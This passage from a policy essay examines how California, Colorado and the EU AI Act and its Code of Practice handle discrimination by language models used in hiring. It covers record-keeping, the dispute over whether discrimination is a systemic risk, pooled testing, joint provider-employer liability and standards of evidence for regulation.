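Record-keeping is the least demanding of the four duties for regulators. They don't need to know which prompts are biased or what ratio is acceptable, because the records matter only if someone later has a reason to examine them. Storage also costs little, since the text of 200 résumés, a prompt and the resulting scores takes up a few megabytes. The main objection is privacy, since a company that keeps applicants' data for years may expose it in a breach. Restricting access would reduce that risk without destroying the evidence.

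California has the more useful rule for a rejected applicant. Since October 2025, its civil-rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions, including the system's inputs and outputs, for at least four years. This should cover the application and the score, and arguably the prompt. An applicant who takes a year to find a lawyer would then still have records to request.

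Colorado's law requires employers to keep only the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" with it, for three years. These may include version identifiers and change logs, but since most of the duties concern notices, an employer could argue that copies of its notices are enough. A developer must keep its own version identifiers and change logs for three years. These would help establish which model an employer used, but the developer does not have to keep the old model running.

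### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, combines several of these duties. Before selling a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, providers must manage its risks, examine their data for bias, prepare technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Employers who use such software must assign a competent person to oversee it, tell applicants they are using it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

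Most of this evidence goes to the authorities, so it helps an applicant only if one of them investigates. The logging duty helps her more directly, but six months is a short time to keep logs. She could easily use up most of that time asking the employer for reasons, waiting for an answer and then approaching an equality body.

These duties fit recruitment software better than a chatbot that an employer prompts itself. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. An employer with 30 staff that uses a chatbot to rank applicants might therefore have to document a model it did not build and cannot inspect. The employer is unlikely to know this, and the authorities would have difficulty finding employers in this position.

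None of the Act's high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in Europe has to rely on equality and data-protection law, and the Act does not require the employer to keep the logs she would need.

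## What providers of general-purpose models should have to do

A small employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot cannot inspect the model behind it, but the model's provider can, and one correction by the provider could reach all 200 employers in the example. The EU AI Act's separate rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest of these rules concern "systemic risk", and lawyers, campaigners and the rules' drafters disagree about whether discrimination counts as one.

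### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

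The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations and falls just short. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and passes. The Commission can also designate a model that has an equivalent impact. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

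This threshold is a poor guide to discrimination. Raman and colleagues point out that even a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, can discriminate severely in lending or hiring. A recruitment tool built on a smaller language model could do as much harm as one built on the largest, but the smaller model's provider would have none of these extra duties.

### Discrimination in four versions of the Code

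A Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must still obey the Act. The place of discrimination in the Code changed considerably between versions.

| Version | Where discrimination appears | What a signatory must do about it |
|---|---|---|
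| First draft, November 2024 | Last in the list of systemic risks | Include it among the systemic risks to assess |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five "selected" systemic risks | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | An appendix of other risks "for potential consideration" | Assess it only if it is foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | An example to draw on when listing possible risks | Assess it fully only if the provider concludes that it is systemic |

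The entry in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* fits the example of the 200 employers almost exactly. It covers the use of a model to build other applications, "potentially transferring illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". It excludes intentional misuse, so it is mainly about unintended bias.

Civil society groups had already found the first draft too narrow. CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024), from a Brussels digital-rights organisation, objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal". A provider might neglect discrimination against a small minority because it was not large-scale, and might test too little because courts had not yet settled how the law applies to AI. The word "illegal" is also a problem because a provider testing its model in isolation cannot know whether a particular job would justify a disparity.

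The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* narrowed its list of risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters called some of the removed risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws would deal with them better. They kept "discriminatory bias" in a separate list of model tendencies that can lead to systemic risks.

Descriptions of the Code often fit only one version. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that discrimination moved from the compulsory list to an optional one, which is true of the third draft. Raman and colleagues describe the Code as covering illegal discrimination, which fits the second draft better than the final text. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final version, took a position between the two. They specified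 four risks that every signatory must assess:

- helping someone to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For any other risk, a signatory follows a process:

1. It lists the risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. The Code gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", and non-discrimination is one of them.
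2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Possible sources include discriminatory bias and the number of businesses that use the model.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

A provider can therefore consider discrimination and set it aside at the last step. If it keeps discrimination on the list, it must develop scenarios of how the harm could occur, evaluate the model, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own, and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. The tests must match the way customers are likely to use the model. For hiring, that should mean realistic prompts with company descriptions and cut-offs, like those of Karvonen and Marks. An employer would learn far more from such results than from the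 stereotype benchmarks in today's system cards.

### The argument for leaving discrimination out

The drafters explained their decision only briefly, but their argument seems to be this:

1. A systemic risk must stem from high-impact capabilities.
2. Discrimination depends on how someone uses a model, not on those capabilities.
3. Discrimination is therefore not a systemic risk, and other laws should deal with it.

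Civil society groups dispute every step. On the definition, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that a model already has to be highly capable to come under these rules, so requiring each risk to stem from those capabilities adds a second condition, which excludes most risks to fundamental rights. CDT also points out that, according to the Act's preamble, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to the Commission from the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, notes that representatives of the EU's legislators had also rejected the narrow reading.

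The drafters have the stronger argument on the definition itself, because it contains the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Reach can show that a risk has a significant impact, but the risk must still meet that condition. However, the preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks that legislators had in mind. The Commission's AI Office did the same in answers from November 2024, apparently reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), which mention "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". It would be odd to give an example that the definition always excludes. The most natural reading is that discrimination can be a systemic risk but isn't always one, which is roughly how the final Code treats it.

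Discrimination does depend on how a model is used, but this doesn't distinguish it from cyberattacks, which also depend on use and are on the list. The signatories of the open letter add that part of the risk comes from how a provider trains its model, before anyone uses it, and the research on bias transfer gives this some support.

A stronger version of the drafters' claim is that more capable models are more useful to hackers but do not discriminate more. CDT replies with a study of dialect in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Tests that change applicants' names support the drafters' claim, since several of the newest models show little or no difference between groups. CDT has better support from Kim, Garg and colleagues, who found correlated errors in larger and more accurate models. As models improve, average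 bias could shrink while the same people are increasingly rejected everywhere, though nobody has yet shown this with real job applicants.

CDT's reply to the last step is its most practical. The Digital Services Act requires only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Markets Act requires no such assessment. Under the AI Act's own high-risk rules, a recruitment-software company has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its product's design or by giving customers technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the company may be unable to do either. The third draft also let model providers withhold from such companies the methods they had used to look for bias in their training data.

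CDT leaves out the EU's equality directives, which cover an employer's decision whatever software it uses, so the law still applies to some discrimination. But an applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can rely on those directives, and the duties for high-risk AI systems that could help her do not start until December 2027.

The drafters also wanted companies to sign, since a voluntary code achieves little if the main providers refuse. According to the open letter, the drafters' explanatory notes referred to making compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories reply that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights, so a code based on them would have the same gap.

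### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission's enforcement powers over providers began in August 2026. They cover new models first and older ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

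These powers are four months old, so providers have little enforcement practice to guide them. Before fining a provider for ignoring discrimination as a systemic risk, the Commission would have to establish that discrimination was such a risk for that model. A provider that had considered the question and written down plausible reasons for its answer would be difficult to penalise, more so than one that had never considered it.

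The duty to report serious incidents may be easier to enforce, though providers can only report incidents they learn of. CDT notes that serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider might have to report a case of discrimination even if it had not listed discrimination as a systemic risk.

### Disclosure and supply-chain reporting

Legislators could go further than the Code, and researchers disagree about how. Raman and colleagues would not require providers to achieve a particular fairness outcome, because a change that helps in one use can do harm in another. For example, some old US property deeds contain clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. A model trained to avoid racist language may be worse at finding those clauses.

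They would require providers to correct flagrant problems, study how their training choices affect bias later on, and disclose which organisations they supply. A provider that cannot afford the research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. The customer lists don't need to be public, since a regulator or certification body could hold them.

Suppose the provider tells a regulator that it supplies a recruitment-software company, and that company lists its 200 employers. The regulator does not need records from all of them. It could pick 20 at random and ask each for its numbers of applicants and interviews by group. With 2,000 applicants per group and interview rates of 20% and 15%,

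z = 0.05 / √(0.175 × 0.825 × 2/2,000) = 4.2

A sample of this size has about a 99% chance of detecting the gap, compared with 15% for a single employer. The other 180 employers would not have to do anything. The regulator could then compare employers that use this model with employers that use a different one.

Supply-chain reporting can miss employers that use ordinary chatbot accounts, because the provider may not know that the customer is using the chatbot for hiring. Providers could ask business customers to declare such uses, but an employer that pastes in a few résumés might not think to declare it. The reporting would work best for recruitment software, which probably handles far more applications than individual recruiters with chatbots do.

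### Joint liability

*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) argues that both providers and deployers should be liable for discriminatory output, and that existing law does not deal well with some of this output. For example, an image generator asked for people in important jobs may mostly draw white men. Thousands of these pictures may have a discriminatory effect even though no single one is clearly unlawful. The paper also calls for compulsory testing and audits as preventive duties in addition to liability.

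If liability is joint, an applicant can recover her whole loss from either company, and the companies divide the bill between themselves. This would spare her the question of whether the model or the prompt caused the disparity. In the earlier example of a five-point gap, a neutral prompt removed three points if the employer changed it first, but only one point if it had already changed the model. Changing the model removed four points or two, depending on the order. One way to divide the gap is to average over both orders:

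prompt: (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points

model: (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 points

The two shares add up to five, so the provider would pay 60% and the employer 40%. Economists call this division the Shapley value. It is a convention for sharing a cost and does not identify a true cause, but it would let the companies settle without making the applicant wait.

Joint liability would also give the provider a reason to test. In the earlier example, each employer expected to pay only $250 in damages, too little to justify a $3,000 test. Expected damages across all 200 employers total 200 × $250 = $50,000, and the provider's 60% share would be $30,000. A $20,000 test of the model on typical hiring prompts would therefore be worth paying for if it prevented most of the harm.

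Providers have good reason to object to joint liability. An employer could write a prompt that openly disfavours women, and it would be unfair to hold the provider liable for that. But a provider might also forbid customers to use its model for hiring and then make no effort to find out whether they obey. A sensible rule would exempt providers from liability for deliberate misuse, but not on the basis of a contract term they never enforce. The applicant would still have to prove a disparity, and joint liability would give her no new records to prove it with.

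### Regulating only the uses

Others would limit binding rules to particular uses of AI. The governments of France, Germany and Italy took this position in a joint paper in November 2023, while EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for the developers of general-purpose models. They also feared that heavier rules would hold back European companies.

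There are good reasons to apply this view to discrimination. One office might use a model to rank nursing applicants while another uses it to write birthday poems, and only the ranking needs a fairness test. The employer knows the job, chooses the cut-off score and has the figures on who gets interviews. Raman and colleagues partly agree, because they want regulators to assess whole systems by how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, who they are and whether they can avoid it. But they also want providers to have duties, because an employer cannot fix a model it did not build.

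If the rules covered only uses of a model, each of the 200 employers would have to investigate a shared cause with too few applicants to detect it. If each employer spent $3,000 on a test, the total would be $600,000, and most of the tests would examine the same model. Employers would still need to do some testing because their prompts differ, but the provider could do the common part once and give them the results.

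### Whether weak evidence is a reason to wait

Since studies of language models in hiring disagree, a legislator might reasonably ask for better evidence before imposing new duties.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if regulators demand too much evidence before they act, they will systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The first aim of AI policy should therefore be to help people identify and study risks, for instance by requiring independent assessments and incident reports.

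*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about evidence as a basis for policy. It calls on legislators to follow scientific findings and to speed up the production of new ones through testing before release, more openness from companies, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. The two papers differ mainly in their concerns. Casper and colleagues fear that companies will exploit uncertainty, while Bommasani and colleagues also want to avoid policy based on hype. Both groups want governments to require companies to produce information before all the harms are proven.

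That conclusion is particularly strong for discrimination, because waiting produces so little evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a model causes the five-point gap at every employer, and otherwise no gap at all. It looks at one employer's figures and finds no significant difference. An employer with the gap produces this result 85% of the time, and one without it 95% of the time, so the chance that the gap exists is now

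(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 47%

The regulator has learned almost nothing. If it instead finds no significant difference in the sample of 20 employers, the chance falls to about 1.5%. A modest duty to report figures could therefore provide evidence that a model is fair as well as evidence that it discriminates, so companies with fair products should welcome it.

The comparison with tobacco is limited because tobacco companies had private evidence that their products were deadly, and nobody has shown that AI providers are hiding comparable evidence about hiring. The mixed results are a good reason not to set a detailed technical standard yet. A rule written in 2024 to stop models from favouring white applicants might have pushed developers to increase an existing bias against white applicants in some models.

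Regulators do not apply one standard of evidence to every risk. CDT Europe complained in 2024 that the Code's drafters gave priority to catastrophic risks with little evidence behind them over discrimination, which researchers had documented repeatedly. Its doubts about cyberattacks now look less justified. But a regulator can accept weak evidence for a rare catastrophe because the harm would be so large, and for discrimination because the first step, collecting a few numbers, takes so little effort.

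A larger danger is that legislators will stop at disclosure. Raman and colleagues warn that transparency may not prevent harm unless people can also obtain redress. New York City lets an employer publish a poor impact ratio and keep using its tool. Colorado replaced a duty of care with notice requirements that applicants cannot enforce in court. Under the Code, the AI Office must protect providers' confidential information, so a rejected applicant may never see a report that would help her. Meanwhile, a company can cite its paperwork as proof that it behaves responsibly.

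Legislators could avoid this by attaching consequences to the information. If a pooled test finds a significant gap between applicants for the same jobs, the law could require the companies responsible to justify it or reduce it by a fixed date, and affected applicants could receive a notice while they still have time to sue. If a company has not kept required records, a court could presume that those records would have supported the applicant. Raman and colleagues similarly argue that incident reports are more useful when deployers have to fix the reported problems.
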